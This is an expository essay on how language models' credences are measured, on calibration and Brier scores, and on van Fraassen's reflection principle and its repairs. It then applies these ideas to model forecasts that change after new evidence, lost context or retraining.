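# Reflection and Self-Prediction of Credences in Language Models

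## What a language model's credence is, and three questions to ask of it

A credence is a degree of confidence in a claim, expressed as a probability between 0 and 1. Someone whose credence in rain tomorrow is 0.8 considers rain four times as likely as a dry day. Philosophers and statisticians have mostly used the word for people. Researchers now also use it for large language models, the neural networks behind systems such as ChatGPT and Claude. They do so because people ask these systems for forecasts and diagnoses and want to know how much to trust the answers.

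A language model's built-in probabilities are about text. The network takes in a passage, split into tokens (words or parts of words), and computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. Software draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the passage and runs the network again. A probability of 0.9 for "Paris" after "The capital of France is" describes how the sentence is likely to continue. Turning that probability into a measure of the model's confidence that Paris is the capital takes a further step, and researchers do this in different ways.

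Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, sort the methods for measuring a model's credence into three kinds: reading the probability of the tokens that affirm or deny a claim, asking the model to state a number, and asking the same question many times and counting the answers. They think scientists who attribute credences to models mean it literally, and that the existence of such states is plausible but unproven. They also doubt that any of the methods is reliable, so measurements could miss credences even if they exist. Calibration and reflection can be studied without settling these questions. "Credence" below means a probability that a model reported or a researcher measured, and the method is always stated. The term does not imply that models have beliefs as people do.

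### One forecast, read three ways

*Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (Wang, Wang and Deng, 2026) asks models to predict, as of July 1, 2026, whether the first estimate of UK economic growth for the second quarter will exceed 0.6%, the first estimate for the previous quarter. The Office for National Statistics was due to publish the answer on August 13. A model could get this question in three forms.

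In the first measurement, the prompt ends with a request for "Yes" or "No", and a researcher reads the probabilities of the next token. "Yes" has 0.19, "No" has 0.76, and the remaining 0.05 goes to words that would begin a longer reply. Dividing 0.19 by 0.95, the combined probability of "Yes" and "No", gives a token credence of 0.20. In the second, the prompt asks for the probability of a "Yes" as a single decimal number only, which is how *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) elicits forecasts. The model writes 0.35. In the third, the model reasons in writing before answering "Yes" or "No". It answers "Yes" in 4 of 100 runs, so its answer frequency is 0.04.

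All three numbers were read correctly. The 0.04 is the oddest, and it arises because a model whose reasoning arrives at 35%, and which must then pick one word, picks "No" nearly every time. Yang and Zhang (2025), in *Failure to Mix*, saw the same behavior in a genetics problem. The prompt described a fragment of RNA that matched two genes equally well, and the right policy was to assign it to gene A 40% of the time. All five models they tried worked out the 40% but then almost never answered "A".

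Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to answer A with probability 0.7 and B with probability 0.3. It answered A in all 200 calls, yet described the distribution correctly in a single call. That description was easy because the prompt supplied the distribution. But on survey questions, where the prompt supplied none, one direct description came about twice as close to the real spread of human answers as a hundred simulated respondents did. These experiments show that a model can give the same answer every time while describing a 70–30 split. They mostly test whether a model can randomize on request, so they don't prove that answer frequency never tracks confidence about facts.

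Answer frequency also depends on a setting called temperature. The network computes a raw score for each token, and the software divides the scores by the temperature before converting them to probabilities. If two tokens have probabilities of 70% and 30% at temperature 1, they have probabilities of about 84% and 16% at 0.5, and 99% and 1% at 0.2. A user can therefore make the same model look more or less sure by changing the temperature. Keeling and Street suggest fixing the temperature at its training value, usually 1, and sampling from the full distribution. For one-token answers, the frequency then converges on the token probability, so two of the three methods give the same result. They differ again when the model reasons before it answers, because the first token is then the start of the reasoning, not the answer. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) gives this warning about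 its own first-token scores.

One weakness of token probabilities is that they depend on the preceding text. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) took answers from five open models on four question sets and scored the same answers after different prompts. Each score was the geometric mean of the answer's token probabilities, so that long answers were not penalized for their length. The mean score was 0.149 when the answers followed the question alone and 0.732 when they followed the prompt that had originally produced them. The instruction in the prompt accounted for most of the change in how this score compared with stated confidence. It is hard to treat a score that changes this much with the instruction as the model's confidence in a fact.

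A stated number is also sampled text, though it looks more direct, and it too depends on how the question is worded. Jhang (2026), in *Hearsay or Fact?*, compared asking for one probability with asking for five weighted estimates and averaging them. With the second method, answers at the extremes of the scale were rarer in all 15 model set-ups, by 6.5 to 39 percentage points.

These methods can be combined. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) lets the model begin a stated probability with "0." and reads off the probability of each possible next digit. Each digit counts as the midpoint of its range, so a 3 counts as 0.35 and a 2 as 0.25. The credence is the average of these values, weighted by the digits' probabilities. If 3 has probability 0.6, 2 has 0.3 and 6 has 0.1, the credence is 0.6 × 0.35 + 0.3 × 0.25 + 0.1 × 0.65 = 0.35.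 This takes into account every number the model might have stated, instead of only the one it sampled, as an ordinary reading does.

The methods capture some of the same information. *Empirical Characterization of Inference-Time Elicited Probability Transformations in Large Language Models* (2026) finds similar trends in stated and token-based credences, with offsets between them, although other work finds them only loosely related. A claim such as "the model is 35% confident" is therefore incomplete without the method used to measure it.

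### Calibration and the Brier score

A model is calibrated if its stated probabilities match how often the claims are true. If it gives 70% to each of ten claims and seven are true, it is calibrated at that level. If only five are true, it looks overconfident, though with ten claims that could be bad luck. A single forecast can't show whether a model is calibrated, because a 35% chance that UK growth will exceed 0.6% is compatible with either outcome.

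Researchers usually summarize calibration with the expected calibration error. They sort the forecasts into bins by probability, find the gap between the average forecast and the share of claims that came true in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of forecasts. For example, if six of ten claims forecast at 0.7 come true, and two of ten forecast at 0.2 do, the gaps are 0.1 and 0, so the error is 0.05.

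A forecaster can score perfectly on this measure and still be useless. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) tested models on 965 questions about news events, of which 28.5% resolved "Yes". A forecaster who gave every question a probability of 28.5% would have had a calibration error of zero without distinguishing likely events from unlikely ones.

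The Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, detects this. It is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 for true, 0 for false), averaged over all forecasts. Lower is better. A forecast of 0.7 scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the claim is true and 0.7² = 0.49 if it is false. The forecaster who gave 28.5% for everything would have scored about 0.204 on those 965 questions. GPT-OSS-120B, an open OpenAI model, did better, scoring 0.186 before any special training, even though its calibration error was 0.110 and the forecaster's was zero.

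The two measures also rank some trained systems differently. In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026), a classifier had the best Brier score, while models trained by reinforcement learning had about half its calibration error. A constant forecast of 0.5 always has a Brier score of 0.25. In the same paper, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, recent models from OpenAI and Anthropic, scored worse than that when they judged scientific evidence without special training. Results on forecasting questions are better but still modest. The best agent that Wang and colleagues tested, which had a news archive and web search, had about 31% less squared error than the constant forecast.

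The Brier score is also a proper scoring rule, which means that a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the probability it holds. It is strictly proper because every other report has a worse expected score. This matters when someone trains or pays a forecaster by its score. The expected score is the average of the possible scores, each weighted by its probability, and lower is better. If a forecaster holds a probability of 0.7, reporting 0.7 gives an expected score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21, while reporting 0.9 gives 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25. In general, holding p and reporting r gives an expected score of p(1 − p) + (r − p)², which is smallest when r equals p. Absolute error is not a proper scoring rule. A forecaster that holds 0.7 has an expected error of 0.42 if it reports 0.7 but only 0.30 if it reports 1, so it does better by exaggerating.

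Many scoring rules are proper, meaning they reward honesty in expectation, but they are not interchangeable in practice. Turtel and colleagues trained GPT-OSS-120B separately on five proper rules. The calibration error afterwards ranged from 0.043 with a logarithmic score to 0.095 with a rule that puts most of its weight on forecasts near 0.5. The main comparison had one training run per rule, so the smaller differences could be noise.

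### Three questions about the same 35%

Suppose the imaginary model that stated 35% on July 1 also gives probabilities for a monthly output figure due in mid-July: 40% that it will be strong and 60% that it will be weak. The model gives 26% to a strong figure followed by quarterly growth above 0.6%. A conditional probability is the probability of one thing on the supposition of another, and we compute it by dividing the probability of both by the probability of the supposition. The model's conditional probability of growth above 0.6% given a strong figure is therefore 0.26 / 0.40, or 65%.

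Calibration is the question of whether the 35% is right. We can answer it only by taking many claims to which the model gave 35% and counting how many came true.

Does the 35% agree with what the model expects to state later? That is the question of reflection. "Expects" has to mean something measurable, so ask the model on July 1 what probability it will state once the output figure is out. It answers 65% after a strong figure and 15% after a weak one. The average, weighted by the model's own probabilities for the two figures, is 0.4 × 65% + 0.6 × 15% = 35%, and the numbers agree. Had it answered 25% for the weak case, the average would be 41%, and the model would be quoting 35% today while forecasting that it will, on average, quote more in two weeks. It would be fair to ask why it doesn't quote more now. (The formal reflection principle in philosophy demands more than this match of averages.)

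Self-prediction concerns whether a model accurately forecasts the credences it will later state. On July 1, the model forecast that it would state 65% if the mid-July figure was strong. The figure was strong, but the model stated 50%, so its forecast was off by 15 points. But its July 1 numbers are still as consistent with one another as before, and the events it gave a 35% chance may still happen 35% of the time.

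Someone who has to act on the forecast today needs calibration. Someone deciding whether to wait for the July figure needs accurate self-prediction, because they are relying on the model's estimate of how much that figure could change its forecast. If the model fails reflection, both can infer that at least one of its numbers needs revising, but not which one.

### What "later" can mean

A person on July 15 remembers July 1, but a language model in its basic form retains nothing from a conversation once the text is gone, and its weights stay fixed between training runs. Researchers therefore have to construct a "later" for the model. They have done so in several ways, and using the same word for all of them tends to hide the differences.

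The most natural time to measure a credence again is after new evidence. In *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?*, Yuan, Ding and Vlachos (2025) matched questions from the forecasting site Metaculus with dated news items, making 1,613 pairs. One prompt gives the question and its date, and the other gives the later date and the news. The update is the difference between the two credences, which they measured with both stated numbers and token probabilities. Jhang does the same with one added sentence, which human annotators had marked as strengthening or weakening a hypothesis, and finds that credences move by an average of 16 to 29 points in the marked direction. The prompts run as separate calls, so the model doesn't see the earlier credence when it produces the later one.

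"Later" can also mean after more reasoning, with no new facts about the world. Jhang compared immediate answers with answers given after written reasoning in two OpenAI models and found a mean downward shift of about two points in each. Upward and downward shifts cancel in this average, so individual credences may have moved much more.

It can also mean in a new conversation, with the same question and the same weights. Any change then comes from random sampling or from the wording. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026), a model rated its confidence in the same answers twice, and the two sets of ratings correlated at 0.63, which is moderate stability. A second question in the same conversation is a different test, because the model can agree perfectly with its earlier numbers by copying them. *From Prompts to Posteriors*, for example, elicits several probabilities in one chat,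 where the earlier numbers stay in view.

Finally, "later" can mean after retraining, which changes the weights. Turtel and colleagues cut GPT-OSS-120B's calibration error from 0.110 to 0.043 with two hundred steps of training using the logarithmic score. But Jang and colleagues studied OLMo-2, whose developers released every stage of its training, and found that its answers moved further from the requested probabilities at each stage after the first. A model that forecasts its own credence after retraining is forecasting the output of different weights, and its current weights may contain no information about how the developer will change them.

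## The reflection principle and the conditions under which it holds

In the growth example, the model's 35% equalled the average of the credences it expected to state later. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen proposed a stricter condition in his 1984 paper *Belief and the Will* and called it Reflection. Write Cr₀ for someone's credences now, Cr₁ for the same person's credences at a later time, A for a claim and r for a number. Reflection is the requirement that

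Cr₀(A | Cr₁(A) = r) = r

In words, her credence in A today, supposing that her credence in A tomorrow will be r, is r. She treats her later self as an expert, much as people treat a good weather service. If she learned only that tomorrow she would be 80% confident of rain at the weekend, she would be 80% confident now. The model with the growth forecast satisfies Reflection if, on July 1, its probability for growth above 0.6% is 65% supposing that it will later state 65%, and 15% supposing that it will later state 15%. Spohn (2023), in *A Generalization of the Reflection Principle*, prefers a stronger version that supposes the later self's credences in every claim about the world, not just A. The one-claim version follows from his and is easier to test.

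The match of averages, or expected-posterior constraint, follows from Reflection in two steps. Suppose the later credence can take the values r₁, r₂ and so on. By the law of total probability, the present credence in A is a sum over those cases:

Cr₀(A) = Σ Cr₀(A | Cr₁(A) = rᵢ) × Cr₀(Cr₁(A) = rᵢ)

Under Reflection, the first factor in each term is just rᵢ, so

Cr₀(A) = Σ rᵢ × Cr₀(Cr₁(A) = rᵢ)

The right-hand side is the average of the possible later credences, each weighted by how likely the person now thinks it is. The converse fails because someone can expect errors in opposite directions that cancel in the average. *Sleeping Beauty Reconsidered* (Halpern, 2018) discusses a still weaker condition, the Generalized Reflection Principle, which requires the present credence to lie between the lowest and highest possible later credences. A model that states 35% today and expects to state either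 40% or 60% next month fails even this condition, whatever weights it gives the two.

### An agent that conditionalizes

An agent conditionalizes when, after learning E and nothing more, it adopts its earlier credence conditional on E. For example, an agent has a credence of 0.30 in A and is about to see the result of a test that comes out positive with probability 0.8 if A is true and 0.2 if A is false. The agent assigns probability 0.30 × 0.8 = 0.24 to "A is true and the test is positive" and 0.70 × 0.2 = 0.14 to "A is false and the test is positive", so the probability of a positive result is 0.38. If the agent conditionalizes, its credence in A rises to 0.24 / 0.38, or 0.632, after a positive result. A negative result has probability 0.62, and after it the credence falls to 0.06 / 0.62, or 0.097. The average of these two credences, weighted by the probability of each result, is 0.38 ×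 0.632 + 0.62 × 0.097 = 0.30, the agent's original credence.

The weighted average would equal the original credence with other numbers too. Multiplying 0.24 / 0.38 by 0.38 gives 0.24, and multiplying 0.06 / 0.62 by 0.62 gives 0.06. These two parts must add up to the original credence of 0.30 because the test must have one of two results.

A credence can be more likely to rise than to fall even when its expected future value equals its current value. *The Principle of Redundant Reflection* (Metodiev, Marsman and colleagues, 2025) describes an analyst with two hypotheses about a repeated trial. Under the first, the chance of success is exactly one half, and under the second, it could be anything from 0 to 1. The analyst starts at even odds, sees five successes in a row, and is now 84% confident of the second hypothesis. Another success has a probability of about 80% and would raise that confidence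 to 90%, while a failure would cut it to 60%. The analyst therefore thinks the credence will probably rise, but its expected value is still 84%. Statisticians call a sequence of probabilities with this property a martingale, a term for a fair game. The expected value is calculated from the analyst's own current probabilities, so if those are wrong, the credence may well rise on average in practice.

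These calculations average over pieces of evidence, whereas the expected-posterior constraint is about later credences. Deriving the constraint from them requires the agent to know how it will respond to each piece of evidence. Suppose the agent with the test will in fact conditionalize, but thinks there is a 50% chance that it would overreact to a positive result and raise its credence to 0.80. Its expected later credence is then 0.38 × (0.5 × 0.632 + 0.5 × 0.80) + 0.06, or 0.332, while its present credence is 0.30. The agent therefore violates the constraint even though it will always update correctly.

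Jonathan Weisberg's 2007 paper, *Conditionalization, Reflection, and Self-Knowledge*, is about this gap. Van Fraassen (1995) had defended Reflection by arguing that anyone who conditionalizes satisfies it. According to Briggs (2009), in *Distorted Reflection*, Weisberg showed that this argument confuses the opinions a person might actually arrive at with the opinions she thinks she might arrive at. Weisberg's own derivation assumes that she knows her present conditional credences, and is certain that she will conditionalize and that she will still know her own credences afterwards. It also assumes that her possible bodies of evidence form a partition, so that she will learn exactly one of them.

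Conversely, *Superconditioning* (Huttegger, 2024) shows that we can represent a shift from one set of credences to several possible later ones as conditioning if and only if a general form of Reflection connects them. This is useful when nobody can say exactly what the agent learned. If the connection holds, conditioning on something could have produced the agent's changes in credence.

### The betting argument

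Van Fraassen's original argument was about money. A Dutch book is a set of bets that guarantees someone a loss even though her own credences make each bet fair when she accepts it. The argument, as Briggs lays it out, has three premises:

1. Someone with a credence of p in A should be willing to buy or sell, for p dollars, a ticket that pays $1 if A is true.
2. If she violates Reflection, a bookmaker can use that willingness to build a Dutch book against her.
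3. Anyone whose credences allow a Dutch book is incoherent.

The second premise needs the most argument. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 25% chance that her later credence in A will be 80%, but her current credence in A, conditional on that, is only 50%. A bookmaker who knows this buys a ticket from her for $50 that pays $100 if A is true, and they agree to cancel the sale if her later credence isn't 80%. They also make a side bet, fair at odds of one to three, in which he pays her $22.50 if her later credence is 80% and she pays him $7.50 if it isn't. If her credence reaches 80%, he sells the ticket back to her for $80, which she now considers the right price.

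In that case he has made $30 on the ticket and lost $22.50 on the side bet, so he is $7.50 ahead. If her credence ends up anywhere else, the ticket sale is cancelled and he collects $7.50 from the side bet. Either way, she loses $7.50 whether A is true or false. In general, with tickets that pay $1, the sure loss is d × (r − n), where n is her present credence in A on the supposition that she will arrive at r, and d is her present credence that she will arrive there. If n is larger than r, the bookmaker takes the other side of each bet. Briggs adds the conditions that d must be above zero, n must be well defined, and she must still have a definite credence in A at the later time.

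The standard betting argument for conditionalization has the same structure as the one for Reflection, with a piece of evidence in place of the later credence. This is a problem for anyone who wants to keep conditionalization but reject Reflection. Rescorla (2016) reports in *Reflecting on Diachronic Dutch Books* that some authors find Reflection so implausible that they conclude all betting arguments that run over time must be flawed.

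### Drugs, forgetting and two clocks

An example from David Christensen (1991) shows why critics find Reflection implausible. He imagined a drug, LSQ, that makes people 99% confident that they can fly by flapping their arms. Someone who is certain that she will take LSQ this evening is also certain that her credence in being able to fly will be 0.99, so Reflection requires it to be 0.99 now.

William Talbott's example, from the same year, involves ordinary forgetting rather than drugs. You are eating spaghetti for dinner, and you know that you will later forget this meal and remember only that you eat spaghetti one night in ten. Your later credence that you had spaghetti tonight will therefore be 0.10, but it would be silly to adopt that credence now, while you are eating the spaghetti.

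Frank Arntzenius (2003) described stranger cases. In one, monks toss a fair coin to decide whether a traveler reaches Shangri-La by the mountains or by the sea. If she goes by sea, they will replace her memories of the voyage with memories of mountains. Suppose she is on the mountain path and can see that she is. She knows that on arrival her credence in having come through the mountains will be only one half. Her memory of the mountains will be genuine, but she won't be able to rule out that the monks planted it, as they would have done if the coin had landed the other way.

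Another case, which Arntzenius credits to John Collins, involves neither drugs nor forgetting. A prisoner has two clocks, one an hour ahead of the other, and thinks each equally likely to be right. A fair coin decides whether the lights go out at midnight (heads) or stay on (tails). When the true time is 11:30, the light is still on. If the slower clock is right, the clocks read 11:30 and 12:30, so the prisoner can't tell whether midnight has passed. Of the four equally likely combinations of clock and coin, he can rule out only the one in which it is 12:30 and the coin landed heads, so his credence in heads is 1/3. If the faster clock is right, the clocks read 10:30 and 11:30, so he knows it is before midnight and his credence in heads is still 1/2. The prisoner can work this out in the early evening, when his credence in heads is 0.5 but his expected credence at 11:30 is 5/12, or about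 0.42.

Halpern, a computer scientist, identifies two background assumptions that these cases violate. They are perfect recall, meaning that agents forget nothing, and synchrony, meaning that they always know what time it is. For claims whose truth doesn't change over time, he proves that agents with both properties update by conditioning and satisfy the Generalized Reflection Principle. Forgetting alone is enough to violate the principle, since someone who has just seen a coin land heads may know that in a year she will give heads a credence of one half. Halpern shows that a loose form of Reflection still holds without synchrony. It requires only that the present credence be some weighted mixture of the possible later ones, and he says that on his definition Reflection doesn't fail for the prisoner. But the weights in that mixture need not be the probabilities of the later credences, so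 the expected-posterior constraint can still fail, as it does for the prisoner.

### Repairing the principle

Christensen responded by denying that credences at different times have to cohere. He thought that believing something on Monday and its opposite on Tuesday is no more inconsistent than two people disagreeing. Briggs thinks this goes too far, because nobody could plan or draw inferences over time without some agreement between earlier and later selves. Briggs instead distinguishes incoherence from self-doubt, the suspicion that one is or will be incoherent, and says that a Dutch book can expose either.

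To tell them apart, Briggs holds the bets fixed and asks whether they would lose money in every possible world, including worlds where the person's credences are different. If the forecaster's later credence turns out not to be 80%, the only bets she has made are the conditional ticket sale and the side bet. With those same two bets, in a world where her credence did reach 80% and A was false, she would keep the $50 for the ticket and collect another $22.50. So the bets lose in every world where her credences lead her to make them, but not in every possible world. The bets against someone who fails to conditionalize do lose in every possible world, provided that she can't be mistaken about her evidence. Briggs can therefore keep the betting argument for conditionalization and reject the one for Reflection. This also fits the drug case, where the person who expects to become overconfident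 isn't being irrational.

Briggs calls the remaining requirement Qualified Reflection. Someone must satisfy Reflection if she is certain that (1) her later credence in A given any body of evidence she might get will match her present credence in A given that evidence, and (2) whatever evidence she becomes certain of will be true. The derivation also assumes that she knows her present conditional credences, that her possible evidence forms a partition, and that she can reasonably be certain that conditionalization is the right way to update. The drug LSQ breaks condition 1 if it distorts her response to true evidence, and condition 2 if it makes her believe false evidence that would have justified her confidence.

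Hardly anyone is certain of these things, so Briggs also gives a formula for everyone else, Distorted Reflection:

Cr₀(A | Cr₁(A) = r) = r − D_r

D_r is the amount by which she expects r to be too high, given that she arrives at r. To compute it, take each way W of arriving there, where each W combines a possible body of evidence with the fact that the later credence is r. Then

D_r = Σ [r − Cr₀(A | W)] × Cr₀(W) / Cr₀(Cr₁(A) = r)

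Briggs works this through for an example from Patrick Maher. Your friend Persi, a magician, is going to tell you how a fair coin landed. You are 90% sure that he knows, and otherwise he will guess. But he is so eloquent that you will end up certain of whatever he tells you. If he reports heads, the chance that he is right is 0.90 plus half of the remaining 0.10, or 0.95. There is only one way to become certain of heads, which is to hear him report it, and that has probability 0.5. So D₁ = (1 − 0.95) × 0.5 / 0.5 = 0.05. On the supposition that you will be certain of heads, your credence in heads now should be 0.95. (Your expected later credence is still 0.5, so this is also a case where the averages match and Reflection fails.)

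The answer doesn't depend on how finely we divide the evidence. Suppose Persi talks faster when he is guessing, but you won't take this into account. A fast report of heads has probability 0.05 and should leave your credence in heads at 0.5, and a slow one has probability 0.45 and should leave it at 1. Then D₁ = (0.5 × 0.05 + 0 × 0.45) / 0.5, which is 0.05 again. In the simplest version of the drug case, where the later credence carries no information about flying, D_r is 0.99 minus the present credence, so the formula returns the present credence and she should ignore the drug.

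Distorted Reflection is a theorem of probability theory, so nobody with coherent credences can violate it. Briggs compares it to Bayes' theorem, which is useful because it breaks a hard quantity into easier ones. The correction does not excuse every departure from Reflection. Luc Bovens described a scientist at a small-town university who has strong evidence for a groundbreaking hypothesis, but knows that scientists like her usually come to doubt their discoveries within three months, and with good reason. She expects true evidence and a sensible response to it, so D_r is zero and Reflection applies in full. It requires her to be less confident now, before the contrary evidence arrives. Briggs accepts that verdict, and it seems right, since she already expects good reasons for doubt to turn up.

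Forgetting calls for a different repair, because in that case the earlier self is more trustworthy. *Reflection and Disagreement* (Elga, 2006) amends Reflection so that a person defers to what her later self would believe if she also had the evidence she has lost. The spaghetti eater then asks what she would think next year if someone reminded her of tonight's dinner. Spohn adds a backward-looking principle, under which someone who thinks her earlier state was better should adopt the credence she learns she had then. His general rule is to defer to whichever state one considers superior. He leaves that judgment to the person, but allows that others can dispute it.

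### Applying the conditions to a language model

A language model can fall short of these conditions in several ways, and the remedies differ.

Language models routinely lose information, because a network can take in only a limited amount of text at once and chat software often drops or summarizes the oldest part of a long conversation. Suppose the model reads the strong output figure, states 65%, and later loses the passage containing the figure. It goes back to 35% even though the 65% was not a mistake, as in Talbott's dinner example. A researcher can apply Elga's version by putting the missing passage back into the later prompt. Spohn's backward-looking principle suggests that if the later model finds a note recording that an earlier run gave 65% with the full file in view, it has reason to move to 65%. Models can also lack Halpern's synchrony, since a prompt without a date may leave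 a model unable to determine whether the event it is forecasting has already happened.

Random sampling causes a different failure. Suppose the model is asked the growth question again with no new information, and will state 35% with probability 0.6, 25% with probability 0.3 and 65% with probability 0.1. The software picks the answer by a random draw that has nothing to do with the British economy. Conditional on the model stating 65%, growth above 0.6% is no more likely than before, so the right credence is still 35% and D_r is 0.30. A model should not satisfy Reflection toward a single sampled number. Measuring both credences as averages over many samples, or from the probabilities of the digits, avoids this problem.

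Wording can also shift credences systematically. In Kim and Kang, for example, scores for identical answers depended heavily on the preceding prompt. If a phrase in the later prompt adds ten points regardless of the news, the expected later credence is ten points too high. A model that can predict this shift should not raise its present credence to match. Researchers can keep the rest of the wording fixed, but adding a news item also changes the prompt, so a control with an irrelevant item of similar length would help.

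Conditionalizing is the hardest condition to secure. Training a network to predict text doesn't guarantee that the probability it states for a claim after reading E will equal the probability it would have stated earlier for the claim given E. In the growth example, the model stated 50% after the strong figure, but conditionalizing required 65%. If it had predicted this on July 1, its expected later credence would have been 0.4 × 50% + 0.6 × 15%, or 29%. It would still have been right to state 35%, because the difference comes from an updating error it expects to make. So a researcher who sees a model state 35% but forecast 29% can't tell from those numbers alone whether the model is inconsistent or is correctly predicting its own mistake. Asking for the conditional probabilities as well would help, if the model can report them accurately.

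Reflection is therefore fairest as a demand when "later" means after new evidence, provided that the later prompt keeps everything in the earlier one, the added material is true, and the credences are averaged over samples. The prompt pairs that Yuan and colleagues used come close to meeting these conditions. How the researcher picks the news also matters. Halpern points out that learning a fact can warrant a different credence from supposing it, because one has to consider how one came to learn it. If researchers show a model only the news that favors "Yes", its credence will rise on average, whether or not the model satisfies Reflection under its own expectations.

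When "later" means a new conversation with the same question and no new information, the average credence shouldn't change, so checking Reflection only tests whether the measurement is stable. Credences that change through reasoning alone are a separate problem, because standard probability theory treats all the reasoning as already done.

Retraining resembles Briggs's example of an agnostic who is thinking of enrolling at William James University, where the professors hold that people may choose what to believe. She expects to come out 90% confident that God exists. She should defer to that future opinion if she thinks the university will make her sensitive to real evidence that she now misses, but not if she thinks it will ruin her judgment. If she expects some of both, she should defer with a correction. The developer can find out which of these effects a round of training had by checking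 how often claims come true when the retrained model gives them 80%. If 70% of them do, then D_r at 80% is about 0.10 for anyone who knows that record and nothing else about the claim.

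## Why calibration does not guarantee reflection, nor reflection calibration

A developer can check a retrained model's calibration by measuring how often the claims it gives 80% credence come true. Even if the model passes this check both before and after retraining, its earlier and later credences can differ on average by a wide and predictable margin. A model's credences can also agree perfectly over time and be badly calibrated throughout.

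### When two calibrated reports must agree

Suppose a system gives each of many claims a probability p₁, and later gives each a second probability p₂. Let Fr(true | p₁ = 0.8) be the share of true claims among those that first received 0.8, and similarly for other values and for p₂. Both sets of probabilities are calibrated if Fr(true | p₁) = p₁ and Fr(true | p₂) = p₂.

For the reports to agree on average, it is enough that the later one makes the earlier one redundant. Someone who knows p₂ then can't improve on it by also looking at p₁:

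Fr(true | p₁, p₂) = p₂

Take all the claims that first received 0.8 and sort them into groups by their later report. By the redundancy condition, the share of true claims in each group equals that group's p₂. So the average of p₂ over all these claims is the share of them that are true, and because p₁ is calibrated, that share is 0.8. In symbols, with E for an average over the claims,

E[p₂ | p₁] = E[Fr(true | p₁, p₂) | p₁] = Fr(true | p₁) = p₁

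Wilkinson and Ferro (2026), in *Calibrated Probability Forecast Sequences and Measure-Valued Martingales*, prove a more general result for any number of forecasts of one outcome. Each forecast is calibrated given all the earlier ones if and only if the sequence is a martingale and the last forecast is calibrated given the whole sequence. They think it reasonable to expect forecasters to be calibrated in this way, because forecasters usually still have the data behind their earlier forecasts and should keep using it. A language model, however, may no longer have the data behind its earlier forecasts.

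### A predictable fall from 0.8 to 0.5

Suppose that half of 1,000 claims are true. With a relevant document in its prompt, a model gives 0.8 to 500 of the claims, 400 of which are true, and 0.2 to the other 500, 100 of which are true. The document is then removed from the prompt, and the model gives every claim 0.5. These later reports are also calibrated, because half the claims are true. But the average later report for claims that first got 0.8 is 0.5, so anyone who knew that the document would be removed could have predicted a fall of 30 percentage points. The earlier reports remain informative, because they separate the claims now at 0.5 into a group that is 80% true and one that is 20% true.

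This case is like Talbott's forgotten dinner, but with a record of outcomes, and Elga's amended version of Reflection handles both in the same way. Under it, the model should defer to the report it would give later if the document were restored, which is 0.8.

The averages do agree in the reverse direction. Among the claims that end at 0.5, the earlier reports average 0.5. Foo and Chang (2026), in *Optimal Stopping in Sequential Clinical Prediction*, call this a reverse martingale. They study what happens when doctors replace a full set of test results with a simple risk score. If each forecast is the best possible given its information, the replacement raises the mean squared error by exactly the mean squared difference between the two forecasts. In the document example, the Brier score rises by 0.3² = 0.09, from 0.16 to 0.25.

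A system can also drift without its score getting any worse. Suppose the model loses one document but gains another that is equally good. Each document correctly indicates whether a claim is true 80% of the time, and their errors are independent. The earlier and later reports are then each either 0.8 or 0.2, and both are calibrated with a Brier score of 0.16. But after a 0.8, the later report is 0.8 with probability 0.68 and 0.2 with probability 0.32, so it averages about 0.61 rather than 0.8. The problem is visible only when the two reports are examined together, because claims that received 0.8 both times are true 94% of the time.

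Strähl and Ziegel (2015), in *Cross-calibration of probabilistic forecasts*, call a forecaster cross-calibrated if it remains calibrated whatever the other forecasters report, and show that this is stricter than calibration. The redundancy condition applies the same idea to p₂, treating the system's earlier report as the other forecaster's. Checking this condition directly takes a lot of data. A test by Feinberg and Stewart sorts claims into boxes by both reports and checks the share of true claims in every box. With five ranges for each report, there are 25 boxes, and claims rarely fall into some of them. Strähl and Ziegel simulated a forecaster that reported the true probabilities, and it passed in only 11% of runs with 10,000 forecasts each and 85% of runs with a million.

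Looking only for drift is easier. Foo and Chang sort cases into bins by the earlier report and average the change within each bin. The bins matter because in the lost-document example, the falls from 0.8 and the rises from 0.2 cancel out, so the average change over all claims is zero.

Foster and Stine (2021), in *Threshold Martingales and the Evolution of Forecasts*, also check how much forecasts move in total. If forecasts start at a probability π and end at 0 or 1 when the outcome is known, their squared changes should add up to π(1 − π) on average, which is 0.25 when π is 0.5. Suppose the model's forecast starts at 0.5, moves to 0.8 or 0.2 when the document is provided, returns to 0.5 when the document is removed, and ends at 0 or 1 when the outcome is known. Its squared changes add up to 0.09 + 0.09 + 0.25 = 0.43, so it has moved more than the 0.25 it should.

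### Consistent and wrong

Suppose a system always gives 0.9 to every claim, although only half the claims are true. Its reports never change, and if it is certain that they never will, it satisfies Reflection as van Fraassen wrote it. But its calibration error is 0.4 and its Brier score is 0.41, much worse than the 0.25 it would get by always giving 0.5.

That system ignores all evidence, but a system that responds to evidence can have the same problem. Wilkinson and Ferro imagine taking a well-calibrated series of forecasts for one event and scoring it against an unrelated event. Forecasts of rain in Exeter, for example, might be scored against football results. The revisions between forecasts would be just as orderly, though presumably none of the forecasts would be close to calibrated for football. A series that fails the martingale test, however, can't meet their standard of calibration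 for any event, because that standard requires each forecast to take account of the earlier ones.

### Whose probabilities the average uses

The lack of drift in these examples is a pattern across many claims, while reflection concerns the model's own expectation of its later credences. In the growth example, we weighted those credences by the model's probabilities for a strong and a weak output figure. Someone with a log of past forecasts would instead weight them by how often strong and weak figures actually occurred.

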